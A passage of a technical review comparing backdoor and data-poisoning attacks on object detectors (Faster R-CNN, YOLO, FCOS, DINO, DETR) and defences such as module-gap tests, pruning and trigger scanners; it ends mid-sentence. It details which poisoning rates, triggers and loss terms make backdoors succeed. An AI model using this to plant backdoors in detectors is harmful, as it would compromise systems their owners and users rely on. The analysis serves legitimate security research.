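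Evidence about the sampling itself has to come from outside the backdoor literature, in research on datasets where annotators missed many objects. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) removed 30% of the boxes from VOC and trained only the proposal network on the remaining boxes, while the second stage trained on complete labels. Accuracy did not change, and they give the same reason as the T-shirt team. This supports the claim about the proposal network fairly directly.

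This explanation leaves open what happens in the second stage, which is its weak point. The better the proposal network resists the poison, the more reliably it keeps proposing the wearer, and the second stage can then learn that this person is background. Wu and colleagues found that missing boxes do harm this stage. When they deleted 30% of the boxes and trained as usual, mAP fell from 81.28 to 76.75. When they also left the matching proposals out of training, it fell only to 79.26. The difference of about 2.5 points comes from objects that the second stage wrongly learned as background, and it grew to more than 5 points when half of the boxes were deleted.

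A detail of Girshick's original recipe may explain why the second stage did not learn to reject the wearer. The recipe requires background crops to have a minimum overlap with a labelled box, which excludes a person who stands well away from everyone with a box. The T-shirt paper does not give its setting. Wu and colleagues counted every proposal with an overlap below 0.5 as background, so their second stage did train on isolated objects. If the T-shirt team's code used the minimum, many of the staged images would not have trained the second stage on the wearer, and random sampling in the proposal network would be only part of the explanation.

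The second stage may instead have learned the backdoor, but too weakly for the attack to count as a success. Wu and colleagues noticed that a detector trained with missing boxes still finds most objects but gives them lower scores, so its accuracy looks good at a low score threshold and falls as the threshold rises. Ma and colleagues give an overlap cut-off for their clips but no score threshold, and they don't report the wearer's scores. If poisoning had cut the wearer's score from 0.95 to 0.6, the wearer would still count as detected at a threshold of 0.5, and the attack would count as a failure. The 14.26% figure is therefore compatible with a Faster R-CNN that ignored the poison and with one that partly learned it.

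A comparison across detector types suggests that sampling is not the whole cause. *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) also credits random sampling with helping two-stage detectors cope with missing boxes, but its results only partly support this. The paper compared RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with focal loss, with a Faster R-CNN that used hard example mining, which trains on the examples with the highest loss. An unlabelled person whom the detector recognises has a very high loss, so hard example mining should select the examples that random sampling tends to skip. With 39% of the boxes missing, Faster R-CNN still lost less accuracy than RetinaNet, 6.1 points against 9.4. With 65% missing, the advantage was gone and both detectors ended at about 60%.

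Faster R-CNN kept some of its robustness even when its sampling was no longer purely random. Its proposal network may still have sampled at random in that experiment, since hard example mining usually applies to the second stage. The two detectors also differ in many other ways, and Zhang and colleagues did not vary the sampling alone either.

They did vary something similar in RetinaNet, a one-stage detector. They reduced the weight of background anchors far from any labelled box, where unlabelled objects are found, and corrected the direction of the training signal for those that looked like objects. On the dataset with 65% of the boxes missing, cutting the weight to a tenth raised accuracy from 60.8% to 66.1%, while cutting it to a hundredth gave 63.1%. This suggests that the weight a detector gives to background affects how much it learns from a missing box. A one-stage detector might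 therefore resist the T-shirt attack if it gave background less weight. Trying this would be a useful test of the idea, but the T-shirt study does not include it.

Rare sampling alone also does not easily explain the size of the effect. At 1.2 well-placed anchors per pass for Faster R-CNN and three for YOLOv3, 50 passes through 552 poisoned images give 33,000 background examples of the wearer for Faster R-CNN and 83,000 for YOLOv3. These are rough counts for an idealised image, but a factor of 2.5 seems too small to lower the success rate from 98% to 4%, unless there is a sharp threshold between the two counts. If there is one, more poisoned images should push Faster R-CNN over it. Chan and colleagues' success against Faster R-CNN at a much higher poisoning rate fits this explanation.

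In the abstract of the preprint, Ma and colleagues wrote that a two-stage detector "cannot be backdoored merely through data poisoning". The 2025 abstract instead describes two-stage detectors as having "greater resistance", which is closer to the evidence. One Faster R-CNN, trained on images of which about 3.5% had a missing box, kept detecting a person whom three one-stage detectors missed. I give that contrast considerable weight because it is very large and holds in five of the six settings. I am much less confident that it extends to two-stage detectors in general. The team also did not test misclassification attacks, since they never labelled the wearer with a false class.

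Dunnett and colleagues have since repeated the deletion attack with other detectors. On traffic signs they found a similar gap, with a success rate of about 4% on Faster R-CNN against 59% on FCOS and 65% on YOLOv5. On COCO the gap disappeared, and the attack succeeded on 40% of objects with Faster R-CNN and 35% with FCOS. FCOS trains on every background location in every pass, so random sampling cannot explain why the attack succeeded less often against it on COCO.

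## The same attacks on FCOS, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and DINO

Chan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in 2022, the same year as the T-shirt preprint. They poisoned COCO and PASCAL VOC, trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 normally on the data, and found that both detectors learned every attack tested. With 20% of the images poisoned, Faster R-CNN missed 80.0% of the triggered people in COCO, and YOLOv3 missed 57.4%. On VOC the rates were 67.3% and 55.3%. Their misclassification attack poisoned 30% of the images and used "person" as the false class. It succeeded on 62.8% of triggered COCO objects with Faster R-CNN and on 59.4% with YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN was also the easier target on VOC.

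Chan and colleagues poisoned their training data much more heavily than the T-shirt study did. They put a trigger on every person in a poisoned image and deleted all of those people's boxes, so one crowded photograph supplied many poisoned examples. In one run, they made sheep disappear instead of people and poisoned only 1% of the images. Faster R-CNN still missed 37.2% of triggered sheep, more than twice its rate in the T-shirt study. Sheep are rare in VOC, though, so 1% of all images may be a large share of the images with sheep in them. The amount of poisoning per class could matter more than the rate over the whole dataset.

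These early rates may not carry over well to other data. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) repeated another of the 2022 attacks, in which one trigger in the corner of an image makes the detector assign the same false class to every object in it. They trained on part of a collection of 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and tested on the rest. With 30% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded on at most 28.9% of attempts against YOLOv3, compared with 48.5% on COCO in the original. With 40% poisoned, the success rate reached 52.2%, but the F1 score on clean images, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 94.2 to 71.5. YOLOv10, a later version, behaved similarly.

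The detectors often gave the false class to clean images about as frequently as to triggered ones, apparently because they had learned that the labels were unreliable. The dataset is tiny, so this is weak evidence about large ones. Liezenga and colleagues also compare their results with the original paper's 75.7% success rate on VOC, which may be a misprint. Chan and colleagues report the same 75.7% for their other misclassification attack on YOLOv3, but write that the corner attack always succeeded less often.

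*Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes UBA, an attack on objects of any class. The attack altered 5% of the training data and used a white patch covering 1% of the object's box. On triggered images, the backdoor lowered mAP from 35.2 to 10.6 for Faster R-CNN, from 35.7 to 7.7 for Sparse R-CNN (which starts from learned proposals), and from 39.2 to 13.5 for TOOD (a one-stage detector). Accuracy on clean images barely changed.

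UBA can lower mAP without making objects disappear, so Luo and colleagues' numbers don't support their conclusion that the attack works "no matter what the model structure is". The numbers also can't be used to rank the three detectors.

### One benchmark for several attacks

Dunnett and colleagues published their re-test and their own attack, BadDet+, in January 2026. They trained FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO on COCO, and the same three plus YOLOv5 on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a set of photographs with labelled signs. They also tested the sign detectors on photographs of real signs carrying a physical trigger.

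The digital trigger is a blue square, a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side and at most 24 pixels wide. On COCO it is always at the object's centre. On signs they placed it high, low or both, trained a separate detector for each arrangement, and averaged the three results under the label "fixed". They trained and tested another set of detectors with triggers at random positions within the sign.

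They compared the following attacks:

- UBA is the zero-size-box attack of Luo and colleagues.
- UBA Box deletes the boxes of triggered objects outright, which extends the 2022 disappearance attack to every class.
- Align leaves all labels alone and scatters triggers in the background. Align Random does the same with triggers of varying size.
- BadDet is the 2022 misclassification attack, which gives triggered objects a false class.
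- Morph pastes extra triggered objects into empty parts of a scene, and serves for either goal.
- BadDet+ also changes the loss function, so it requires training control.

The benchmark takes its poisoning rates for the older attacks from the original papers, but it lists 25% for UBA, while Luo and colleagues report 5%. It is therefore unclear how much poisoned data the UBA runs used, though one result suggests it was more than 5%. UBA cut Faster R-CNN's clean mAP on COCO from 37.0 to 20.4 in the re-test, whereas Luo and colleagues measured a drop from 37.4 to 36.9.

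### Deleted boxes

UBA Box is the attack most similar to the T-shirt attack, since both only remove boxes. The table gives the share of triggered objects that each detector missed after training on the poisoned data.

| Detector | Signs, fixed positions | Signs, random positions | COCO | Clean mAP on COCO, without and with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 59.0% | 27.5% | 35.1% | 39.2, 37.3 |
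| Faster R-CNN | 4.2% | 3.9% | 39.7% | 37.0, 36.6 |
| DINO | 94.4% | 87.2% | 97.4% | 50.4, 38.0 |
| YOLOv5 | 65.1% | 17.3% | not tested | not tested |

The T-shirt result also holds for traffic signs, with a different trigger and different training code. Faster R-CNN still detected about 96% of the triggered signs. Poisoning lowered its clean mAP from 55.3 to 50.4 but produced almost no backdoor. DINO missed 94% of triggered signs and lost only three points of clean mAP. Ma and colleagues had not tested a transformer, and DINO's result on signs is the strongest evidence so far that at least one transformer detector learns from deleted boxes more readily than older designs.

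It is also hard to reconcile with Dunnett and colleagues' conclusion that disappearance attacks are "consistently unreliable" when the attacker cannot influence training. Their conclusion holds for three of their four sign detectors.

The near-equal COCO rates of Faster R-CNN and FCOS are hard to interpret because Dunnett and colleagues count an object as a success even if the detector would have missed it anyway, and COCO contains many small, half-hidden objects. They don't report the rate for a clean detector on the same triggered images.

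Their misclassification test gives a rough upper bound on ordinary misses. In that test, a backdoored FCOS still detected 76% of triggered COCO objects under their real class, so ordinary misses can't account for much more than 24%. That leaves at least about 11 of FCOS's 35 points to the backdoor. The same calculation gives no useful bound for Faster R-CNN, whose entire 40% could in principle be ordinary misses. Faster R-CNN may have learned the backdoor on COCO, but these figures don't show that it did.

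DINO's 97% on COCO is too high for this explanation, but the attack also lowered clean mAP from 50.4 to 38.0. An owner who knows roughly what DINO should score would notice that drop, and a detector that has become worse at finding objects in general will also miss more of the triggered ones. Every attack in the benchmark lowered DINO's clean mAP on COCO by at least four points, including those that barely lowered it for FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

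Moving the trigger around within the sign cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 17% on YOLOv5 and from 59% to 28% on FCOS, but only from 94% to 87% on DINO. Chan and colleagues had found that moving the trigger at random made almost no difference. Faster R-CNN missed 67.8% of triggered people in VOC, compared with 67.3% when the trigger was always in the corner. Their heavier poisoning may have covered enough trigger positions to make up for the variety. They also used a fixed 29-pixel-wide trigger on people, whose boxes are usually larger than traffic signs.

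The zero-size boxes of the original UBA had similar success rates to deletion on FCOS, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5. On DINO, they matched deletion on COCO with a 98% success rate, but made the detector miss only 28% of triggered signs. Dunnett and colleagues do not explain the difference. A zero-size label keeps the object's real class, so training must still match it with a query and teach that query the class, whereas a deleted label leaves nothing to match. This would make zero-size boxes a weaker poison than deletion, but it doesn't explain why they were weaker only on signs.

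The detectors ranked differently again on signs under the disappearance version of Morph. DINO missed 64% of triggered signs and YOLOv5 missed 54%, while FCOS and Faster R-CNN each missed 13%. Clean accuracy also fell sharply for the two susceptible detectors, from 60.9 to 45.6 for YOLOv5 and from 59.3 to 41.4 for DINO.

### Triggers in the background

An attacker can teach a detector to ignore triggered objects without changing any labels. In *Attacking by Aligning*, Cheng, Hu and Cheng (2023) scattered five small patches of coloured noise over the background of each poisoned training image and left all the objects' boxes correct. The detector was trained to classify the patches as background, as it would be for any other background area, so it came to associate them with background. When the patch later appeared on an object, the detector tended to treat that spot as background. Heat maps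 show that YOLOv3's objectness scores and Faster R-CNN's proposal scores both drop at the patch.

Cheng and colleagues counted missed objects more carefully than most studies do. They placed the trigger only on objects that the same detector had found without it and that were at least five times as wide and as tall as the trigger. They also tested clean detectors on triggered images. The clean detectors missed between 1.6% and 6.6% of the objects, while the backdoored detectors missed 93.5% (YOLOv3), 85.9% (YOLOv8), 77.0% (Faster R-CNN) and 50.7% (DETR).

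These figures suggest that DETR resists best, and they probably understate the difference, because Cheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images for the two YOLO detectors and 100% for Faster R-CNN and DETR. YOLOv3 reached 92.6% with 5% of the images poisoned and 43.9% with 1%. A detector that trains on all its background seems to need far less of this poison than Faster R-CNN, which trains on only a sample of it. That fits the sampling explanation for the T-shirt result, although Cheng and colleagues don't say why they chose such different rates.

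When Dunnett and colleagues re-tested the attacks, most of the differences between detectors disappeared. With a trigger that scaled with the object, Align made FCOS miss 33% of triggered COCO objects, Faster R-CNN 38% and DINO 32%. When the trigger was the same size in testing as in training, the rates were 56%, 62% and 51%, so much of the attack's earlier success came from its fixed trigger size. Align Random, which trains on patches of many sizes, raised the rates with scaled triggers to 55%, 62% and 80%.

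DINO therefore goes from the least affected detector to the most affected when only the variety of patch sizes in training changes. Its clean mAP again fell by 12 points in that run. Faster R-CNN is also less resistant here than on signs with deleted boxes. It can evidently learn to treat a trigger as background when enough of the background contains triggers.

### False classes

For the misclassification attack, each cell below gives the attack success rate first and the true detection rate second.

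| Detector | Signs, fixed positions | Signs, random positions | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.3%, 34.5% | 84.9%, 67.0% | 99.5%, 75.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7%, 85.7% | 94.0%, 97.9% | 99.5%, 44.7% |
| DINO | 94.1%, 5.8% | 83.4%, 14.4% | 99.3%, 58.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 96.6%, 3.1% | 93.3%, 7.6% | not tested |

The detectors differ little in ASR. All three tested on COCO assigned the attacker's class to more than 99% of triggered objects, and all four did so on more than 93% of signs with fixed triggers. This is consistent with the expectation that a false class gives a much stronger training signal than a missing box.

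The detectors differ in their true detection rate. With triggers at random places, Faster R-CNN labelled 94% of triggered signs with the false class and 98% with the real one, so almost every sign received both labels. DINO and YOLOv5 mostly replaced the signs' real class with the false one.

Faster R-CNN's results under the two attacks are more alike than the success rates suggest. On signs, it still detected the real class on 96% of triggered objects after the deletion attack and on 86% after the misclassification attack. Poisoned labels could make it output a wrong box, but it usually kept the right one as well. The counts of positive examples in its second stage correctly predicted that it would learn a false class easily, but not that it would keep detecting the real class so often.

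### Does one-to-one matching explain the pattern?

Dunnett and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to label assignment. They group DINO and YOLO as detectors with one-to-one matching, and Faster R-CNN and FCOS as detectors that match several predictions to each object. They argue that one-to-one matching puts the whole class loss for a triggered object on a single prediction, which pushes out the real class. One-to-many matching spreads the loss over several overlapping predictions, and one of them may keep the real class.

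The sign results fit this grouping, with true detection rates of 6% for DINO and 3% for YOLOv5, compared with 34% for FCOS and 86% for Faster R-CNN.

One-to-one matching alone does not explain the COCO results. DINO, which uses it, kept the real class on 58% of triggered objects, while Faster R-CNN kept it on 45%. If one-to-one matching were enough to remove the real class, DINO should have kept it less often than Faster R-CNN on both datasets.

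YOLOv5 is a further problem because its matching isn't one-to-one. Its developer, Ultralytics, confirms in its documentation that a single object can produce several positive targets, and so does MMYOLO's *Algorithm principles and implementation with YOLOv5*, the guide to an independent implementation. YOLOv5 therefore belongs with FCOS and Faster R-CNN, yet it has the lowest true detection rate of all.

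The classification loss, which Dunnett and colleagues give as a second cause, may explain YOLOv5 better. YOLOv5 uses binary cross-entropy for each class separately, which penalises even a modest score for the real class. FCOS and DINO use focal loss, which penalises such scores very little. If a triggered stop sign has a "stop" score of 0.2, the gradient that pushes the score down is about nine times as strong under cross-entropy as under focal loss with the usual exponent. A score that stays at 0.2 or 0.3 can still produce a second box, depending on the threshold.

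FCOS and DINO both use focal loss, which makes them the fairest pair for testing the matching rule. DINO has the lower true detection rate on signs (6% against 34%) and on COCO (58% against 76%), as the matching explanation predicts. The two detectors also differ in many other ways, including attention and DINO's denoising queries, so the comparison supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the matching rule.

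Neither cause explains the Faster R-CNN result. Its second stage uses a softmax, so a crop that clearly shows the trigger should lose the real class, yet Faster R-CNN has the highest true detection rate on signs of the four detectors. The surviving real-class boxes probably come from other crops of the same sign, but a matching rule does little to explain why the trigger wouldn't affect those crops.

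Dunnett and colleagues offer a more general explanation for disappearance attacks, which is that the few background examples created by deleting a box have little effect among thousands of others. This would make deletion a weaker attack than a false class on every detector. It is weaker on FCOS, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, but on DINO the two attacks succeed about equally often, with 97% against 99% on COCO and 94% for both on signs.

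Here one-to-one matching may matter more than Dunnett and colleagues suggest. FCOS has dozens of locations on a triggered object, and training must push all of them below the score threshold, because any one left above it can still produce a box. In DINO, one query normally detects each object, and training already pushes the others towards "no object", so fewer predictions have to change before the object disappears. This is an inference from the matching rules, and no experiment in the benchmark varies the matching within one detector.

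The gap between the two datasets suggests causes other than architecture. For the misclassification attack, Dunnett and colleagues put the trigger on one object in each poisoned image. At the 2022 paper's 30% poisoning rate, and with about seven objects in an average COCO image, that is roughly 4% of all objects. Chan and colleagues put the trigger on every object in their poisoned images, about 30% of all objects, and gave them all the false class.

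That heavier poison seems to have removed the real class more thoroughly. Chan and colleagues scored the backdoored detectors on triggered COCO images against the true labels. Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 5.3 and YOLOv3 had 9.8, compared with 36.1 and 53.4 on clean images. The extra "person" boxes can lower the average precision of only one class in 80, so a drop this large means that most correctly labelled boxes disappeared or scored very low. Faster R-CNN showed no special tendency to keep the real class in that experiment. The larger trigger may also have contributed to the drop.

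A higher poisoning rate did not have this effect in the 2026 attacks. Dunnett and colleagues raised the rate on signs until every image with a suitable sign contained one triggered sign. DINO and YOLOv5 produced fewer duplicates as the rate rose, but FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced them at the highest rate. An important difference could be that untouched objects in the same image keep their correct labels, which teaches the detector to retain its usual classes.

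The starting weights also differ. The sign detectors started from weights trained on COCO and trained for 50 epochs at a reduced learning rate, while the COCO detectors followed each model's official training recipe. Between signs and COCO, the benchmark changes the starting weights, the number of classes, the number of poisoned objects and the length of training together, so the change in DINO's true detection rate from 6% to 58% could come from any of them.

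Small differences between detectors also deserve little weight. When Dunnett and colleagues changed the trigger for their own attack from blue to green, the disappearance rate on FCOS rose from 84% to 96%. A ten-point gap between two detectors could therefore come from the choice of trigger, but the gap between 4% and 94% on signs is too large to explain that way.

### What changes when the attacker controls training

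BadDet+ combines poisoned images with an extra loss term. The term penalises any prediction that overlaps a triggered object's true box and still gives a high score to the object's real class. It is close to zero for everything else, so it should have little effect on the detector's behaviour on clean images.

With this penalty, the disappearance attack succeeded on 97.0% of triggered COCO objects with FCOS, 98.5% with Faster R-CNN and 97.6% with DINO. On signs with fixed triggers, its success rate ranged from 93% to 98% across the four detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 95% of triggered signs, up from 4% with deletion alone. The misclassification attack reduced the true detection rate on COCO to about 3% or less on all three detectors, and the false class still appeared on at least 97% of triggered objects.

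The penalty applies to every prediction that overlaps the object, regardless of label assignment, so it bypasses the sampling, matching and background weighting that distinguish the detectors in ordinary training. With the penalty, the large differences between the detectors disappear. This suggests that all of these networks can represent the backdoor, and that Faster R-CNN resists it on signs because deleting a box produces only a weak training signal under its normal rules.

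Dunnett and colleagues' mathematical analysis leads to the same expectation. It assumes that the network's features are fixed and the final class layer is linear, in which case the penalty always lowers the real class's score on triggered objects. The argument does not depend on the type of detector.

The comparison with the poisoning-only attacks does not fully isolate the effect of BadDet+'s loss, because Dunnett and colleagues also changed the starting point and the poisoning rate. They fine-tuned fully trained clean detectors on data with a poisoning rate of 50%. They showed separately that raising the poisoning rate of the older disappearance attacks on signs mostly raised attack success while lowering clean accuracy. DINO again lost clean accuracy on COCO, where its mAP fell from 50.4 to 44.4.

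YOLOv5 is the exception, which supports the idea that the class loss matters. In the misclassification attack on signs, poisoned labels worked better without the penalty. The false class appeared on 97% of triggered signs without it and 92% with it, while the real class was still detected on 3% and 8%, respectively. Dunnett and colleagues think that cross-entropy already strongly suppresses the real class, so the penalty only repeats this effect and distorts the scores.

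Differences between detector types were also small under another attack. *AnywhereDoor* (2025) backdoored Faster R-CNN and DETR so that a single model supports several attack goals, using faint perturbations instead of a visible patch. In one of its two removal settings on COCO, the attack succeeded in 97.1% of cases with Faster R-CNN and 94.9% with DETR. In the other, the rates were 54.1% and 55.5%. But the backdoored detectors reached clean mAPs of only 29.2 and 22.0, while Cheng and colleagues had measured about 40 for clean versions of both. The backdoored detectors may therefore be poorly trained, which makes their similar success rates weaker evidence about well-trained versions.

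## Where the trigger acts inside the network: proposals, image crops and the class head

With its extra loss term, BadDet+ succeeded on almost every triggered object in all the detectors tested, so each of these networks can hold a backdoor. It is much less clear which part of the network holds it. In Faster R-CNN, a missing box may be caused by the proposal network or by the class head, which classifies each crop in the second stage. The backbone may also be the cause, because both later stages fail if the trigger produces features that resemble empty background.

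An owner who knew which part of a backdoored detector was at fault could replace it and keep the rest. Most research on where the trigger acts comes from people building defences. They look for a measurable anomaly in a backdoored detector and then offer an explanation, which is usually less well documented than the anomaly itself.

### Two stages that disagree

If a backdoor sits in one module, that module should disagree with its neighbour whenever the trigger appears. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, turned this idea into a test for two-stage detectors. For each proposal i, the test takes the proposal network's score r_i and the class head's score p_i and computes the gap

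s_i = |r_i − p_i|.

The detection method measures the gap between the proposal network's score for an object and the class head's score. If the proposal network gives a person 0.9 and the class head gives "person" 0.85, the gap is 0.05. If a trigger makes the class head lower its score to 0.1, the gap grows to 0.8. The method drops gaps below a small cut-off, averages the rest into a number μ, and flags the detector if μ exceeds 0.58.

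Zhang used the zero-size-box attack of Luo and colleagues on COCO, with the same white patch and poisoning rate. The four detectors were Faster R-CNN; a version of it with feature grids at several resolutions (FPN); Mask R-CNN, which also outlines objects; and Double-Head R-CNN, which classifies and locates objects with separate heads. To repair a flagged detector, Zhang randomly reinitializes the module judged most inconsistent, then fine-tunes the whole detector on a small clean dataset. The table gives average precision as a percentage, averaged over overlap cut-offs.

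| Detector | μ, clean | μ, backdoored | Triggered images: backdoored, fine-tuned only, reset and fine-tuned | Clean images: same three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 8.8, 14.9, 28.5 | 33.7, 28.1, 28.5 |
| Faster R-CNN with FPN | 0.49 | 0.63 | 9.5, 14.9, 29.1 | 36.7, 30.8, 29.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.51 | 0.72 | 9.8, 16.4, 30.1 | 37.3, 31.3, 30.1 |
| Double-Head R-CNN | 0.46 | 0.61 | 10.5, 17.1, 31.8 | 38.4, 32.3, 31.8 |

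The test classifies all four pairs correctly, but the clean Faster R-CNN and the backdoored Double-Head R-CNN are both only 0.03 from the threshold. Zhang trained five versions of each detector but did not report how much μ varied among them. Clean detectors already have a large gap because the class head normally rejects most proposals.

The gap also can't identify the faulty module, because |r − p| equals |p − r|. Zhang uses a backdoored class head as the running example but does not list which module was reset in each detector.

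The repair is the more direct evidence about location. If resetting one module removes a backdoor that survives ordinary fine-tuning, that module presumably carried the backdoor. But Zhang did not reset the other module for comparison. A detector with one random module makes large errors at first, so fine-tuning changes all its weights more than usual, which could erase a backdoor anywhere in the network.

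Zhang reports the same average precision on triggered images as on clean ones for all four repaired detectors, to three decimals, at every reported overlap cut-off and object size. A white patch in the middle of every object should change at least a few detections, even in a detector that never saw poisoned data, so an error in the evaluation or the table seems more likely than a perfect repair.

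Zhang also claims that clean accuracy falls by less than 4%. The repaired detectors lost 5.2 to 7.6 points of average precision compared with their backdoored versions. Most of that loss also occurs with plain fine-tuning, and the reset adds at most 1.7 points. The claimed 90% improvement over fine-tuning seems to compare average precisions (28.5 is 91% more than 14.9), not the share of backdoors removed.

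The later re-test on Faster R-CNN showed that the attack's zero-size boxes can lower mAP without hiding the objects. Zhang measured only average precision, so some of what the repair fixed may have been phantom boxes.

The defence's detection algorithm also takes triggered images as input, which an owner rarely has, even though Zhang describes a defender with a small set of clean images. In BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues name Zhang's method as the only repair designed specifically for object-detection backdoors. In their later work on fine-tuning, they call for methods that cover more kinds of detector and do not assume access to backdoor data.

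Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, re-tested the module gap on Faster R-CNN. They used attacks in which a single trigger affects every object in the scene, with 18 backdoored and 18 clean detectors for each combination of attack and dataset. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored detector scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

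The module gap reached 0.79 on VOC and 0.60 on COCO when the trigger hid all objects, and 0.91 on VOC and 0.40 on COCO when the trigger gave all objects a false class. The gap was 0.00 on both datasets when the trigger filled the image with phantom boxes.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to these attacks corrupting both branches of the detector, which removes the disagreement between modules. That explanation would fit a result near 0.5. A result of 0.00 means that every backdoored detector had a smaller gap than every clean one, so the gap separated the two groups perfectly, but in the wrong direction. The class head had probably learned to accept proposals that it would normally reject, which brought its scores closer to those of the proposal network.

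The gap can therefore grow or shrink depending on the attack, and sometimes it should barely change. In the background-trigger attack of Cheng and colleagues, the proposal scores fell at the patch. If the class head also classifies the patch as background, the outputs of the two modules match and the detector still misses the object. The same goes for the T-shirt team's training-control attack, which pushed the backbone to produce the features of a blank patch. Resetting the class head would not change those features.

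### Does cropping cut the trigger apart?

When a backdoor attack on an image classifier supports many goals at once, it often spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. According to *AnywhereDoor*, region-based detectors can break such a trigger between their two stages, because each proposal covers only part of the image and so only a fragment of the pattern.

The attack tiles a 30 by 30 pixel trigger across the whole image. A generator network, trained together with the detector, produces the trigger, which changes each pixel by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels. A VOC image of 1000 by 600 pixels holds 660 complete copies, and a box of 100 by 200 pixels contains at least ten of them wherever it lies.

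The cropping argument applies strictly to R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, which cropped proposals from the image itself. Faster R-CNN crops them from the feature grid, where each entry depends on a neighbourhood of pixels that can extend well beyond the proposal, so the second stage may still respond to parts of a pattern outside the box. Experiments are needed to determine whether the fragments are a problem.

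The table gives attack success rates for four of the attack's five goals. The attacker controls training and poisons half of every batch. "One class" means that only objects of a chosen class should change, and the rate is averaged over classes. For mislabelling one class, the experiments used pairs drawn from five classes: person, car, bus, bicycle and motorbike.

| Dataset and detector | Clean mAP, without and with the backdoor | Remove everything | Remove one class | Mislabel everything | Mislabel one class |
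|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 55.9, 53.1 | 97.5% | 86.2% | 97.8% | 80.6% |
| VOC, DETR | 63.9, 61.0 | 96.6% | 91.1% | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| VOC, YOLOv3 | 40.0, 38.1 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 95.6% | 52.2% |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 31.9, 29.2 | 97.1% | 54.1% | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| COCO, DETR | 25.2, 22.0 | 94.9% | 55.5% | 98.6% | 59.6% |
| COCO, YOLOv3 | 27.3, 26.1 | 96.5% | 54.7% | 79.6% | 31.4% |

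Clean mAP on COCO was low, probably because the experimenters shrank the images to 500 by 300 pixels. The backdoor contributed little, since detectors trained without it scored only 1 to 3 points higher.

With a tiled trigger, Faster R-CNN, which crops, is about as easy to manipulate as DETR, which doesn't, so if cropping is an obstacle, tiling is enough to overcome it. Showing that cropping is an obstacle would require removing the tiling from all three detectors and finding the largest drop in attack success on Faster R-CNN. The experimenters removed it only in their default setting, Faster R-CNN on VOC, and reported a substantial drop for attacks on a single class.

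That restriction counts against the cropping argument, because if the class head couldn't recognise a fragment of the trigger, attacks on every object should fail too. The difficulty is more likely in telling the triggers apart. The attack supports 384 goals on VOC, and repeating the patch gives the detector many chances to identify which one applies. Repetition could help a convolutional detector that uses no crops for the same reason.

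Triggers also transferred between detectors. The experimenters froze a generator trained with one detector and used it to train another. Patches made for Faster R-CNN worked nearly as well on DETR, and vice versa, so a patch doesn't need to be tailored to the proposal step. All of these patches were tiled, though, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of tiling.

YOLOv3 resisted mislabelling most, although it has no proposals to crop. *AnywhereDoor* attributes this to a structural difference that it doesn't specify. YOLOv3's label assignment would allow the real class to survive on neighbouring anchors, which could lower the success rate for mislabelling everything. That can't explain the 52.2% for mislabelling one class on VOC, because that measure requires only that a box with the false class appears. Training may matter more. Both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN were trained with stochastic gradient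 descent, but YOLOv3's learning rate was 0.0001 and Faster R-CNN's was 0.02. YOLOv3 may have changed too slowly to learn all the goals.

One defence tested on the backdoored Faster R-CNN bears more directly on location. Pruning deletes the channels that respond least to clean images, on the theory that a backdoor occupies channels that normal detection leaves idle. It cut clean mAP from 53.1 to 18.3. Even so, the trigger still removed 61.1% of objects when the goal was to remove everything, and mislabelled 90.0% when the goal was to mislabel everything. The backdoor evidently did not sit in a few spare channels that an owner could delete cheaply. Part of it seems to share channels with ordinary detection. (An attacker who controls training and plants hundreds of goals may well produce a more widespread backdoor than a few deleted boxes would.)

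### Candidates before duplicate removal

A trigger may affect only some of the candidate boxes that a detector produces for an object before non-maximum suppression. In *Django* (2023), Shen, Cheng and colleagues recorded the scores, with and without the trigger, of every candidate that overlapped a triggered object by at least 0.5.

In a detector with a misclassification backdoor, the trigger raised the false class's score on about ten of the 84 candidates around the object. On the others, the average rise was at most 10⁻¹⁰. In a detector with a disappearance backdoor, 85% of the surrounding candidates were already classified as background without the trigger, and the trigger changed only the remaining 15%. The candidates' index numbers run to about 8,700, which fits SSD, a one-stage detector with 8,732 candidates.

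These measurements cover only two models, but they help explain the benchmark results. A misclassification backdoor can change a few candidates and leave the rest with the real class, so a correct box can survive beside the false one. A disappearance attack needs to change only a small share of candidates, because most of those near the object never detected it.

Shen and colleagues used this finding to build a scanner, which searches for a small patch that makes a suspect detector misbehave. An ordinary search averages the loss over all nearby candidates, so the few that matter have little effect on the result. The scanner instead gives the most weight to candidates close to changing class. On synthetic traffic-sign scenes, its AUROC was 0.916 for SSD, 0.875 for Faster R-CNN and 0.916 for DETR.

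Before searching, the scanner shortlists pairs of classes that the attacker might have linked. To include the right pair reliably, the shortlist needed fewer than 100 pairs for SSD and DETR, but around 200 for Faster R-CNN. Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because the backdoor signal is less prominent in two-stage training, though they did not test it. That explanation would agree with the weak response to deleted boxes on signs.

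The shortlist relies on an effect called backdoor leakage. On clean images of the class under attack, the raw predictions of a backdoored detector already lean towards the attacker's class. Wang and colleagues built their method, DistScan, on a related effect across all classes. They run the detector on clean images, discard raw predictions with a score below 0.0005, and count how many of the rest belong to each class. They then compare these shares, P, with the share of each class in the training data, R, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence

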